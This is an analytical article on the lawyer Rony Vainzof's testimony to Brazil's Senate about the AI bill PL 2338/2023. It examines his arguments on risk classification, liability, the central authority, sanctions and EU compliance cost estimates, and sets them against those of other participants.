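# Rony Vainzof's testimony to the Brazilian Senate on the AI bill PL 2338/2023

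## The bill, the Senate committee and Vainzof's role

PL 2338/2023 is a bill to regulate artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024. In between, senators took advice from dozens of outsiders, including Rony Vainzof, a Brazilian data-protection lawyer who spoke for business federations in São Paulo. He argued for a flexible law that would leave much of its enforcement to existing sector regulators.

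### From three earlier bills to Pacheco's

The Senate already had three AI bills before it. Senators Styvenson Valentim and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo had introduced PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. The third, PL 21/2020, came from Eduardo Bismarck of the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house. The Chamber had already approved it, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*.

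Senator Eduardo Gomes, who later reported on all of these bills together, describes PL 21/2020 as ten articles of foundations, principles and guidelines. Several specialists thought it lacked substance. At a hearing in May 2022, transcribed in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Raquel Lima Saraiva of the research institute IP.rec asked what an authority could inspect under a law without sanctions or measurable duties. Anderson Schreiber, a professor of civil law, objected to a clause favouring fault-based liability, under which a victim must prove that somebody was careless.

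A commission of jurists held that hearing. Pacheco had set up the commission in 2022 to draft a substitute text, a full rewrite of the bill. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes wrote its report. Pacheco then introduced the commission's draft as his own bill.

Fabricio da Mota Alves, a member of the commission, told senators in October 2023 that the jurists had worked from the Chamber's text and improved it, and that it was a mistake to treat the two bills as rivals (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). This account is generous, since Bismarck's bill was a statement of principles, while Pacheco's had rights, duties, liability rules, an authority and fines. In *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023),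 the law firm Campos Thomaz called the new bill largely inspired by European legislation.

### The 2023 text in outline

Schertel Mendes explained the bill to senators in three parts: principles and rights, risk classes with the duties attached to them, and supervision.

The rights applied to anyone affected by an AI system. People could learn that they were dealing with a machine, ask for an explanation of a decision, contest decisions with significant legal effects, and request human participation. They also had rights to non-discrimination and privacy.

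The bill regulated AI according to risk, with heavier rules for uses that could do more harm. Suppliers had to make a preliminary assessment of a system's risk class before putting it on the market. The bill prohibited uses that posed "excessive risk". According to a summary by BMA Advogados, another law firm, these included systems that use subliminal techniques to push people into harmful behaviour, and systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability to the same end. Article 17 of Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023) listed the next category, high-risk systems, including those used in credit scoring, recruitment and autonomous vehicles. Vainzof later objected to fixing such a list in the statute.

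The bill placed duties on suppliers, who develop or sell an AI system, and on operators, who use one in their own activity. For high-risk systems, they had to keep documentation, test accuracy and robustness, manage their data and make results explainable. These systems also needed an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of possible effects on people's rights and of the measures to counter those effects. The assessment's conclusions were to be public, except for trade secrets.

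The bill set two liability rules. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems were liable for damage whether or not they were at fault. For all other systems, the bill presumed the company was at fault unless it proved it had taken due care. Both rules were stricter than the one in PL 21/2020.

Schertel Mendes called the bill's system of supervision a hybrid. The executive would designate one authority to coordinate the law's application, and the existing sector agencies would work alongside it. Companies would have to report serious incidents to that authority, which could impose sanctions including warnings, fines of up to 50 million reais per infraction and the suspension of a system.

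### How the bill moved through the Senate

On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate created a temporary internal committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' report and the AI bills. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, Senator Marcos Pontes was vice-chair and Senator Gomes was rapporteur, the legislator who writes the committee's report and proposes new wording. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024) lists 13 full members and 13 substitutes. The committee's original term was 120 days, but it was still holding hearings more than a year later.

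A committee of this kind starts with hearings. To propose one, a senator files a request that names the subject and often the guests, and the committee votes on it. In one request on this bill, *Requerimento*, Pontes proposed a startup founder, the software association ABES and a representative of the national industry confederation, among others. Senators therefore choose who speaks, so a place on a panel is a sign of access.

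The rapporteur then presents a report with a substitute text. Other senators file amendments, which the rapporteur accepts or rejects, and the committee votes. By 18 June 2024 the committee had received amendments numbered up to 55, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). The same agenda marks the bill "não terminativo", which means that the full Senate had to vote on it as well as the committee. The Senate voted on 10 December 2024 under an urgency procedure, after the party blocs had reached a deal and the committee had approved the text, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported.

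Once the Senate plenary passes a bill, it goes to the Chamber of Deputies and returns to the Senate if the deputies change it. PL 2338/2023 went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). A special committee there held twelve hearings between May and September 2025, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) studied.

### Whom the committee heard

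The fullest account of the CTIA's hearings is *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil*, a 2026 master's dissertation from the University of Brasília by Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes, who shares a surname with the rapporteur. She analysed the transcripts of 14 hearings between October 2023 and September 2024 and counted 104 speakers, 89 of them outside guests. Senators gave less precise figures. Senator Gomes spoke of ten hearings and 80 people at the end of October 2023, and Senator Viana spoke of almost 70 specialists the following June.

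By her count, 47% of the speakers came from the public sector, 28% from the third sector and 25% from the private sector. Women made up 26.9%. Only five of the 104 spoke for groups outside the technical, political and business elite: one Indigenous leader, one Black activist, one trade unionist and two musicians. She concludes that the committee heard a negotiation among experts, and that the resulting law would lack sufficient democratic legitimacy.

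However, her sector figures are an unreliable measure of business's share of the time. She classifies several employers' and industry bodies, such as the newspaper publishers' association and the national health confederation, as third sector, and the two musicians as private sector. She lists Vainzof, number 95, as "civil society" by function and "private" by sector.

The dissertation's appendix lists Vainzof for Fiesp, the federation of industries of São Paulo state, which matches the transcript of 31 October 2023. The appendix gives each person a single line, however often they spoke, so he could have appeared before the committee more than once, but nothing in the dissertation suggests that he did.

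### Vainzof's roles and the records he left

Vainzof advised Fecomercio-SP, the federation of commerce, services and tourism businesses of São Paulo state. He was director of the defence and security department at Fiesp, and Senator Pontes introduced him by that title in Senado Federal's *13ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He was executive secretary of the Fórum Empresarial, a group of business associations, when he signed the letter published as Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). His last known statement to the Senate on the bill is in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), the record of a plenary debate.

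| Date | Occasion | For whom | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2022 | Jurists' commission, panel on supervision | Fecomercio | Minutes and transcript |
| 31 October 2023 | CTIA hearing on AI and cybercrime | Fiesp | Transcript |
| 3 May 2024 | Written comments to the CTIA on its preliminary text | 24 business entities | Joint letter |
| 11 June 2024 | Thematic debate of the full Senate | Fecomercio-SP | Transcript |

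Vainzof spoke for both Fiesp and Fecomercio, so any agreement between his speeches for the two federations may reflect only his own views. The letter is better evidence of how widely businesses shared a view, since its 24 signatories came from more than ten sectors.

A coalition letter sets out what all its members could accept, so readers can't tell which members wanted a given request, how strongly they wanted it, or whether Vainzof would have put it that way himself.

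The transcripts record what Vainzof said, the questions he was asked and the ones he left unanswered, but not what happened outside the hearing room. In October 2023 he reminded Senator Pontes that the two had already been together at Fiesp and at Fecomercio, and the hearing transcript has no further detail about those meetings.

The bill texts are the hardest records to use because we can compare versions to see what senators adopted, but not why. Senator Viana said in June 2024 that the rapporteur's text had incorporated more than a hundred suggestions. If one of Vainzof's requests appears in a later version, he may have persuaded the rapporteur, or someone else may have made the same request.

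### His first appearance, in 2022

Vainzof spoke to the jurists' commission on a panel about how the state should supervise AI, a year before Pacheco introduced his bill. The transcript includes his speech and his answers.

Vainzof began by arguing that risk has to be judged sector by sector and case by case, because a customer-service chatbot, a credit score and a robot-assisted operation are very different. He said the law should set general guardrails, above all for high-risk uses, and sector regulators should apply them.

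Vainzof acknowledged the harms of AI. He described Compas, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend and can disadvantage Black people, and a recruitment system that had learned to prefer men. A New Zealand passport system had rejected photographs of people of Asian descent because it misclassified their eyes as closed. He also cited an Italian food-delivery app that was fined 2.5 million euros over automated decisions about its couriers, and a Hungarian bank that had analysed callers' voices to assess their emotional state.

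The last two cases support his argument more than he pointed out, because existing authorities had punished both companies without any special AI law. Compas supports it less, since none of the regulators he went on to name oversees the criminal courts.

For enforcement, he proposed co-regulation, which he also called regulated self-regulation. Parliament would write minimum governance requirements into the law. Self-regulatory bodies would turn these into codes of conduct for each sector, which the sector's public authority could then recognise. Private monitoring bodies could apply the codes, leaving the authorities to check whether the codes and monitors worked.

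Vainzof saw no need for a new regulator because the data protection authority, the consumer secretariat, the competition authority, the central bank and the health agencies could each act in their own field. He also wanted a council linked to the science ministry, made up of regulators, companies, academics and civil society, to give guidance and help the authorities cooperate.

The commission's members questioned the weak points. Frederico Quadros D'Almeida worried that a regulator might put its sector's interests ahead of the public's, for example by giving up privacy for better medicine. Clara Iglesias Keller observed that councils in Brazilian public administration traditionally advise on policy rather than carry it out. Estela Aranha asked who would protect people in sectors without a regulator, and later said that only ten sectors of the economy had a regulatory agency.

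Vainzof replied to the first point that minimum requirements in the law, together with the council's guidance, would keep sector regulators aligned. He told another member, Bruno Bioni, that a central authority was "not what I defend", though he accepted that one could coexist with self-regulation. He would rely on existing sector laws for penalties and on the courts for civil liability. He conceded that PL 21/2020 lacked minimum guarantees of governance. He did not respond to Keller's point or Aranha's, though his own list partly addresses Aranha's, since the data protection and consumer bodies work across the whole economy.

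Sanctions are the harder problem. If a new law creates a duty, such as testing a system for bias, and the only penalties are those in older sector laws, a company that ignores the duty may face no administrative penalty. Vainzof had recommended the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's internet law of 2014, as a better model than the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018, because AI is a technology, while data protection is a right. Mota Alves replied at the end of the panel that the Marco Civil was a splendid law, but that its sanctions model had failed because it named no body to apply the penalties.

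Others shared Vainzof's resistance to a new authority. Saraiva, from civil society, thought it unnecessary to add more regulators, and Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist, doubted that any single body could regulate a general-purpose tool. Paloma Mendes Saldanha, of an association for public data governance, wanted an independent regulator with a multidisciplinary staff.

The jurists' draft kept the sector agencies, as Vainzof had asked, and allowed companies and associations to write codes of good practice. But it also placed a coordinating authority over the agencies and gave that authority its own power to impose sanctions. The bill the senators were considering when he testified in October 2023 was contrary to his position on both the authority and its sanctions.

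## What he told the committee in 2023 and in the joint letter of May 2024

On 31 October 2023 Vainzof had ten minutes to speak for Fiesp before the CTIA, in a hearing chaired by Senator Pontes. Senator Gomes had requested the hearing to discuss how criminals use AI and how the criminal justice system should respond, so the bill was only part of its subject. The other guests were Carlos Oliveira of the European Commission, Tarcízio da Silva of the Mozilla Foundation, Roberta Pimentel of the military prosecution service and Carlos Sobral of the justice ministry.

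### The speech on AI and cybercrime

Most of the speech was about crime. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Vainzof warned that three seconds of audio are enough to fake a voice for a kidnapping scam. He said that deepfakes (synthetic images or recordings of real people) could also threaten the facial recognition that companies use to identify customers. He showed senators MetaGPT, a "software factory" in which AI agents act as manager, architect and engineer, and asked them to imagine a criminal organisation that worked the same way.

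Some of his evidence was weak. He presented a Stanford University chart of rising AI incidents up to 2021, but AI use was rising too, so the chart can't show whether each use had become more dangerous. He also cited a Europol forecast, writing on his slide that 90% of online content "may be" synthetic by 2026 but saying in his speech that it would be. He didn't explain how Europol had reached the figure.

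A survey of more than 1,600 companies, apparently by the consultancy McKinsey, was more useful. In it, 56% of the companies considered inaccuracy a risk of AI, but only 32% were working to reduce it. For cybersecurity, the figures were 53% and 38%. These figures count against Vainzof's preference for self-regulation, because they suggest that many companies recognise a risk but do nothing to reduce it.

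His main technical proposal was to detect AI-generated content automatically, using machine-readable watermarks or seals. He cited a paper from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group. He also cited two documents from the day before the hearing, the American executive order on AI and the G7's guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI. The principles are part of the G7's Hiroshima process, which had its own slide.

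However, he didn't ask senators to make such marks compulsory. Gomes included that requirement six months later in Article 19 of his preliminary text, as reproduced in *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024), a submission from the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana.

### Seven suggestions

Vainzof, in *IA no Cibercime*, the slides for his talk, closed with seven numbered suggestions. Only some of them concern the bill.

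| No. | Suggestion | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national plan for AI, with investment, research and training | Public policy |
| 2 | Regulate uses of AI, not the technology, through adaptable rules | The bill |
| 3 | Put risk criteria in the law and leave the assessment to the sector using AI | The bill |
| 4 | Set general governance guardrails and rely on self-regulation and co-regulation | The bill |
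| 5 | Reward responsible companies, support startups and create regulatory sandboxes | Both |
| 6 | Take part in international forums and seek common standards | Public policy |
| 7 | Digital sovereignty and international cooperation agreements | Public policy |

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. The cooperation agreements were the only suggestion Vainzof tied directly to crime. He wanted them to make investigations and court decisions effective against platforms and criminals.

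The third suggestion mattered most for the bill, which fixed a list of high-risk uses in Article 17. Vainzof argued that many uses of AI in health could be high-risk and others not, and that perhaps only the health sector could work out which. He didn't make clear whether "the sector" meant its regulator or its companies, though in 2022 he had given both a role. The omission is serious because a company that sells a diagnostic tool has an interest in a low risk rating.

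Earlier in the hearing, Silva had argued for stricter rules. He thought principles alone were not enough given the harms already on record, and that Brazil needed stronger safeguards than Europe because it has more human rights violations. He also wanted the bill to ban facial recognition in public spaces. Vainzof repeated Silva's figure of 1,600 recorded AI incidents but didn't answer his argument.

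Senator Pontes agreed with Vainzof about the national plan and about judging risk within each sector. Pontes complained that the bill treated whole sectors as high-risk, when AI that helps a doctor diagnose breast cancer reduces risk and AI that performs surgery raises it. That criticism doesn't fit all of Article 17, which named particular uses such as credit scoring. Pontes had already said before Vainzof spoke that the law should regulate uses and that a new AI agency must not clash with existing ones, so the exchange doesn't show that Vainzof persuaded him.

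A member of the public asked how the law would punish people who use AI for cybercrime. Vainzof replied that existing offences apply whatever tool is used to commit them. He cited a 2018 Supreme Court decision about a man who had uploaded child pornography in 1996, when the law punished only photographing or publishing it. He said the court reasoned that killing someone is homicide whether the killer uses a gun or a knife.

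This answer is good on crimes, but it is a poor guide to the bill. None of the offences he mentioned imposes a duty to test and document an AI system before anyone suffers harm.

### The consultation of April and May 2024

Gomes presented a preliminary substitute text on 24 April 2024. He called it a provisional view rather than a formal report and invited criticism (Senado Federal, *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). The text kept the hybrid supervision of Pacheco's bill and organised it into a national system, the SIA. Gomes thanked Fecomercio and the software association ABES, among many others, for alerting him to the need to use Brazil's existing regulators. He looked favourably on the government's request that the ANPD, the national data protection authority, coordinate the system.

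The committee would take suggestions until 8 May, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). That left two weeks to study about 70 articles. ITS Rio, a technology and society institute, covered only a few issues in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) and gave the short deadline as the reason.

The Senate nevertheless received more than 2,000 pages. By 17 May it had published none of them, according to ITS Rio's *Requerimento por transparência na consulta pública do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* (2024). The institute noted that the jurists' commission had published all 102 contributions it received, and asked the CTIA to do the same at once. The institute also reported that the committee had extended the deadline to 22 May, but still considered this too short.

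The complaint was justified. Until the Senate released the submissions, outsiders could read only those that their authors had published, and couldn't tell how many other groups had made the same requests as the business entities.

### The case for caution

The joint letter from Fórum Empresarial reached the committee during those two weeks. Vainzof signed it on 3 May for 24 entities, including associations of software companies, shopping centres, pension funds, private universities and startups. The signatories included Fecomercio-SP but not Fiesp. The letter's requests are therefore the coalition's, even where they match what Vainzof had said under his own name.

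The signatories began by saying that most Brazilian organisations were still learning about AI and running their first trials. Brazil ranked 35th in one international AI index and 16th in another, although it had the world's ninth-largest economy. The signatories feared that excessive rules would make the country less competitive.

The rankings don't support that fear very well. Brazil had no general AI law at the time, so such a law can't explain its ranking. They are a better argument for the investment and training Vainzof had requested in 2023.

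The signatories' procedural argument was stronger. The bill had grown from about 40 articles to 70, and they said nobody had debated many of the additions. The committee nevertheless planned to vote in May so the law could be in place by the G20 summit in November. The signatories asked for a longer and wider consultation, a study of the bill's impact, and a check that it fitted the government's revision of its national AI strategy.

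They acknowledged that AI could worsen discrimination, disinformation and the concentration of power. They welcomed the text's greater role for sector regulators, flexible criteria for high-risk systems, certification, self-regulation and sandboxes, but objected to its provisions on the central authority, liability, new rights, sanctions and governance duties.

### The central authority

Under the preliminary text, the central authority would ensure the law applied consistently, while sector agencies would set technical rules for their own markets. The authority, working with the other SIA members, could also change a system's risk class or order an algorithmic impact assessment.

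The signatories objected to putting one body above the others, which they expected to cause disputes over jurisdiction. They asked the Senate to delete the articles on the authority's functions and powers, and to make the SIA a collegiate body in which no agency outranked another.

However, they defended the ANPD's precedence over other bodies on personal data, which the LGPD already provides. They needed to explain why precedence would create uncertainty for AI if it works for personal data. They also didn't explain what would happen if two agencies disagreed, or answer Aranha's 2022 question about sectors without a regulator. Gomes had given such sectors as a reason for having a coordinator.

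The consumer association Idec (2024) made the opposite complaint in its own comments, sent on 8 May. It accepted that Congress has limited power to designate the authority, but argued that leaving the authority undefined would create gaps and legal uncertainty.

Idec has the better argument. Companies that fear conflicting orders need someone who can resolve them, and a committee of equals may fail to do so. The signatories' concern would justify a clearer division of powers, a much smaller change than deleting the authority's powers.

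### Liability for damage

Article 32 of the preliminary text kept the two liability rules of Pacheco's bill: strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and presumed fault for the rest.

The business entities opposed both rules. They argued that the Civil Code and the consumer code already provide for strict liability, and that a new regime would discourage investment or make AI more expensive. They preferred existing law and regulated self-regulation, in which minimum governance standards would show companies and judges what due care means.

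Idec wanted strict and joint liability for every AI system, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible. It argued that the people harmed know far less about a system than its developers do, and that reversing the burden of proof would not be enough to correct this. It also noted that Brazil's Constitution makes public bodies strictly liable, so a rule of presumed fault for them would be unconstitutional.

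Both sides agree that the consumer code already imposes strict liability. If they are right, Article 32 would have changed little for companies selling to consumers, and the extra cost that the signatories feared would have to come from non-consumer relationships. The signatories did not estimate that cost.

Idec made the stronger case on the difficulty of proof, and the signatories had no answer on public bodies. But that doesn't mean every low-risk system needs strict liability. Neither side offered evidence on the number of claims or their cost, so that part of the dispute cannot be settled from their submissions.

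### New rights

The signatories warned that the new rights would apply to every system with a layer of AI. They predicted an unprecedented number of lawsuits, since almost all Brazilian organisations would soon use such systems. Judges, rather than sector authorities and self-regulatory bodies, which have more technical knowledge, would then assess AI systems. The signatories didn't specify which rights they wanted to remove.

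Idec thought the rights had become too weak. Gomes had removed Article 12 of the 2023 bill, on discrimination, and left only a brief provision in Article 8. Idec also objected that stronger protections were limited to high-risk systems or those with significant legal effects, and asked for rights to information and explanation regardless of a system's risk level. If Idec's reading is correct, the signatories exaggerated how widely the more demanding rights would apply.

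On discrimination, the signatories relied on the LGPD, which already includes a non-discrimination principle that the ANPD can enforce. Idec responded to the same problem by citing research on credit scoring at Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus. The research found an 83% correlation between the use of the first three postcode digits and where non-white people live.

A correlation shows how a neutral-looking criterion can stand in for race, though it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. The article that Idec wanted restored explicitly covered such criteria and still allowed companies to justify reasonable distinctions. That is clearer than a general principle, so Idec has the better argument here. Its demand for explanations from every system is harder to defend, because some automated decisions are too trivial to be worth explaining.

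Idec also asked the Senate to classify credit scoring as high-risk. The signatories had praised the text for leaving such decisions to regulators, who would apply criteria including scale, discriminatory potential and lack of transparency. Credit scoring would probably meet several of these, but Idec wanted the law to guarantee that classification.

### Sanctions and governance duties

The signatories opposed any new administrative sanctions. They argued that authorities can already punish misuse of AI under the consumer code, the LGPD and the Marco Civil, so a new regime would punish the same conduct twice. This may be true of their example, a biased system that uses personal data. But without new sanctions, a company that skipped the new preliminary assessment might face no penalty, which is the same gap as in Vainzof's 2022 proposal.

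The signatories also called the governance duties excessively dense, complex and costly. The bill required companies to keep records of every preliminary assessment, whatever the risk. For high-risk systems, Article 18 also required a governance officer, technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and measures against bias. The signatories wanted a more flexible law that would let regulators choose suitable measures for each use.

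The preliminary text, as Instituto Alana reproduced it, already contained much of that flexibility. The authority could simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, and could relax the general governance duties after considering the number of people affected, the company's market share and whether it was a small business or startup. A company that disagreed with a high-risk classification could petition the authorities.

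The signatories mentioned none of these provisions. They could fairly have objected that companies would have to wait for future regulations to know which duties applied to them. But the central authority would grant the exemptions, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA. By asking the Senate to delete the authority's powers, the signatories risked losing the relief they wanted, unless senators let the collegiate body grant the exemptions instead.

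## The speech to the full Senate on 11 June 2024

On 11 June 2024, Vainzof spoke for Fecomercio-SP in the Senate chamber, in a debate for all senators rather than a CTIA meeting. Senator Gomes had presented his formal report and a new substitute text the previous Friday. He told the chamber that the committee would vote the next day and the full Senate a week later, so there seemed to be little time left for objections.

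According to the Senado Federal transcript, Vainzof said he had felt more comfortable in the same chamber in 2018, when the subject was the LGPD and people agreed on the approach. He welcomed two changes in the new text and announced ten further points, which he did not number. Four were objections to particular provisions, and the total reaches ten only if one counts his remarks on existing law, foreign models, costs and timing.

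### The changes he welcomed

The first change, which he said Fecomercio had requested, was to civil liability. Gomes (2024) had dropped the bill's special liability rules and left the consumer code and the Civil Code to govern claims for damage.

Businesses had won less than this suggests, because the Civil Code already imposes strict liability for activities that are risky by nature, and the new text required judges to consider the AI law's definition of high risk when applying that rule. Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the finance ministry's secretary for economic reforms, warned that courts might then apply strict liability to every high-risk system, including one that a doctor uses, but Vainzof didn't mention the problem.

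The second change let sector regulators decide which uses counted as high-risk in their own markets and gave their technical rules precedence within the SIA. The central authority would have full powers only in sectors without a regulator, which addressed the gap Estela Aranha had pointed out to him in 2022.

### Whether existing law is enough

Vainzof then asked what existing laws failed to protect. He went through four kinds of harm and named the laws he thought already covered them.

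| Harm | Laws he named |
|---|---|
| Unlawful discriminatory bias | LGPD |
| Unauthorised use of children's data and images | LGPD, Civil Code, child and adolescent statute |
| Lack of transparency towards users | Consumer code, Civil Code, and the LGPD for personal data |
| Errors, failures and "hallucinations" (invented output) | Consumer code, Civil Code, Marco Civil |

He made two exceptions. He thought copyright law needed updating and that deepfakes made for illicit purposes needed regulation. Even there he preferred rules for a specific context, like those the electoral court had recently issued for elections.

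These laws help people who know that an AI system has harmed them. Ana Frazão, a law professor at the University of Brasília, had told senators that people often don't know such systems are judging them, and so can't defend their rights. Someone refused a loan can complain of discrimination under the LGPD only if she has reason to suspect it.

Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a network that monitors public security, had said that his project recorded 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil involving facial recognition, mostly of Black people. He also cited American studies of three facial recognition programs, all of which made more errors with Black women than with white men.

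The LGPD does not apply to data processing done solely for public security, so Vainzof's answer on bias does not cover these detentions. He spoke after Nunes and did not address them.

Nunes warned against weakening rights for the sake of innovation that vulnerable groups often cannot use. He also criticised the bill, which banned real-time facial recognition in public spaces but made exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, fugitives and people caught committing certain crimes. The bill would have helped the people he described only if senators narrowed those exceptions.

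### The right to human participation

Vainzof first objected to Article 5, item III, which he said gave people a right to human participation in the decisions of any AI system, whatever its risk. He predicted mass litigation, said the rule would make AI systems almost unworkable in Brazil, and asked senators to delete it.

He also accused the report of contradicting itself. He quoted a sentence from Gomes's explanation for rejecting an amendment that would have required AI always to be a mere aid to human decisions. Gomes had written that this was not always possible, because some systems have to act alone, such as the automatic settings of a digital camera or the controls that protect an electrical network.

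Vainzof was right that the opening words of Article 5 granted its rights regardless of risk. But he left out the end of item III, which made human participation depend on the context, the system's level of risk and the state of the technology.

Ana Paula Bialer, a digital rights lawyer, had mentioned AI that manages stock so that a pharmacy doesn't run out of a medicine. If the system forecast sales and placed orders by itself, and a customer found the shelf empty, the customer might try to rely on Article 5, because the bill protected people affected "directly or indirectly". On Vainzof's reading, the pharmacy would need an employee to take part in every order or risk a lawsuit.

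Under the full wording, a judge would also consider that the system had made no decision about her personally and that its risk was low. The judge would probably require very little, perhaps only that staff be able to correct an order.

Companies might reasonably want more certainty, since the text didn't define human participation or specify when a system could do without it. Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, had made a similar complaint about the bill's principle of human supervision.

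Even without the right in item III, people would have had a right under Article 6 to human intervention or review where a system was high-risk or had significant legal effects. Still, limiting item III to decisions about people would have met most of Vainzof's concern without deleting the item.

Bialer saw a different danger for simple systems. Article 15 let regulators add uses to the high-risk list based on at least one of twelve criteria. The first was large-scale use, and she pointed out that AI normally works on a large scale. Regulators would also have had to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, but being added to the list was a more plausible way for stock management to face heavy duties than the one Vainzof described.

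### The two assessments

Vainzof next asked senators to delete Article 12, which covered the preliminary assessment. The new text required both the developer of a system and the company using it to carry out an assessment and keep the record for five years, whatever the system's risk.

Vainzof did not use the best argument for his request, which was in Gomes's report. Gomes wrote that spellcheckers, antivirus programs and most video games posed no significant risk and needed no specific regulation, yet Article 12 required an assessment of them too, unless a sector regulator simplified or waived it. Vainzof also did not mention that, in the pharmacy example, the shop and its software supplier would each have had to assess the stock system.

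However, deleting Article 12 would have left nothing to trigger the bill's algorithmic impact assessment, which was compulsory only when the preliminary assessment had found a system to be high-risk. Vainzof didn't suggest another way to classify systems.

The text also defined the preliminary assessment as a self-assessment, which is close to the self-regulation he had recommended since 2022. A legal exemption for trivial uses would have been better.

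His third objection was that the bill described the impact assessment in too much detail. He asked whether a law needed to set out the skills of the people who carry out the assessment. This was a poor example, because Article 26 required only someone with the necessary technical, scientific, regulatory and legal knowledge.

Article 27 would have supported his argument better. It prescribed four stages for the assessment: preparation, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring. It also listed seven things to record, including the system's benefits, the number of people it might affect and the training given to staff. Other articles required companies to involve affected groups where possible and to update the assessment throughout the system's life.

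Kaufman thought that complex and costly duties like these favoured large companies, which can afford lawyers and AI specialists. The text allowed regulators to simplify the assessment for some companies, and let any company combine it with the impact report that the LGPD may require.

### Two punishments for one act

Vainzof's fourth objection, also made in the May letter, was that new administrative sanctions could punish a company twice for the same conduct. He acknowledged that the text had improved but said it still left legal uncertainty.

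He was right about this, because Article 46 stated that the AI authority's sanctions did not replace those in the consumer code, the LGPD or other laws.

The AI authority had to consider other administrative penalties for the same act, but only once they were final. If a consumer agency fined a bank over a biased credit model, the authority could impose its own fine while the bank's appeal was pending, without considering the first.

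Marcos Antônio da Silva Costa, a federal prosecutor, also warned that unclear coordination could lead to double regulation. But Costa wanted a dedicated AI regulator, while Vainzof objected to the new sanctions themselves. A cap on combined fines, or a rule on which authority acts first, would have dealt with double punishment while keeping the new duties enforceable.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

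Vainzof cited the United Kingdom as a good example. There, existing regulators for data protection, communications and finance were applying five general principles under the laws they already enforced. He called the Brazilian approach "extremely opposite".

That was an exaggeration, since he had just praised the bill for the powers it gave sector regulators. The difference was that Brazil would add legal duties and a coordinating authority. Britain's Labour government, elected the following month, promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to create those rules by the end of 2025.

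Vainzof's American example was the executive order in which President Biden told federal departments to develop standards and guidelines for AI. It was a weak model for legislators, because a president issues such an order to the executive branch and the next president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

Vainzof described the European Union's AI Act, with its 113 articles and 13 annexes, as dense and at risk of becoming obsolete. He added that Brazil's text went further in its rights for users and its preliminary assessment of every system.

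Vainzof was right about the assessment. The EU AI Act requires a documented assessment from providers who claim that a system on its high-risk list is not high-risk, but it does not require one for all AI. He was only partly correct about rights, because the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions.

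The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its obligations for high-risk AI systems. The proposal gives some support to Vainzof's advice that Brazil watch how other countries' rules worked before passing its own.

### The European cost figures

To show what such a law might cost, Vainzof said that in 2021 complying with the EU Act was expected to cost 31 billion euros, which could reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He said a small company using high-risk AI would pay more than 400,000 euros and could lose 40% of its revenue.

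Vainzof named no source for the figures of 31 billion and almost 20%. Both appear in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The 31 billion was a five-year total, which Vainzof didn't mention.

He also changed the figures for small firms. He said the cost was more than 400,000 euros, but Mueller put it at "up to" 400,000 euros in the study's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The 40% figure referred to profits, according to the findings quoted in The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021).

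Losing 40% of profit is very different from losing 40% of revenue. For a firm with sales of 10 million euros and a profit of 1 million, a cost of 400,000 euros takes 40% of profit but equals 4% of revenue. A 40% fall in revenue would be 4 million euros, ten times as much.

The original estimate also has problems. ITIF's version of the same study, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), explains that the Center combined the Commission's impact assessment with further analyses. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, responded that the Center had based its figures on a study that CEPS and two partners had carried out for that assessment. The 31 billion figure was therefore a projection from existing estimates, and it concerned a draft law.

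It also depended on how quickly companies adopted AI. The Commission wanted 75% of European businesses to use AI by the end of the decade, which ITIF said could be up to ten times as many as in 2021. Wider use increases the total cost of compliance even if the cost per system stays the same, but it should also increase the benefits, which a cost estimate doesn't include.

Some critics focused on who had produced the study. The Next Web advised readers to look up think tanks' board members before trusting their reports, and *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* called the Center a "high-profile US lobbyist". This is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The second critique also faulted the Commission's own cost analysis, so senators had no undisputed figure instead.

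The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a later article calling for the Act's delay, still used the €31 billion estimate in its headline. It also put a small firm's loss at up to 40% of profits.

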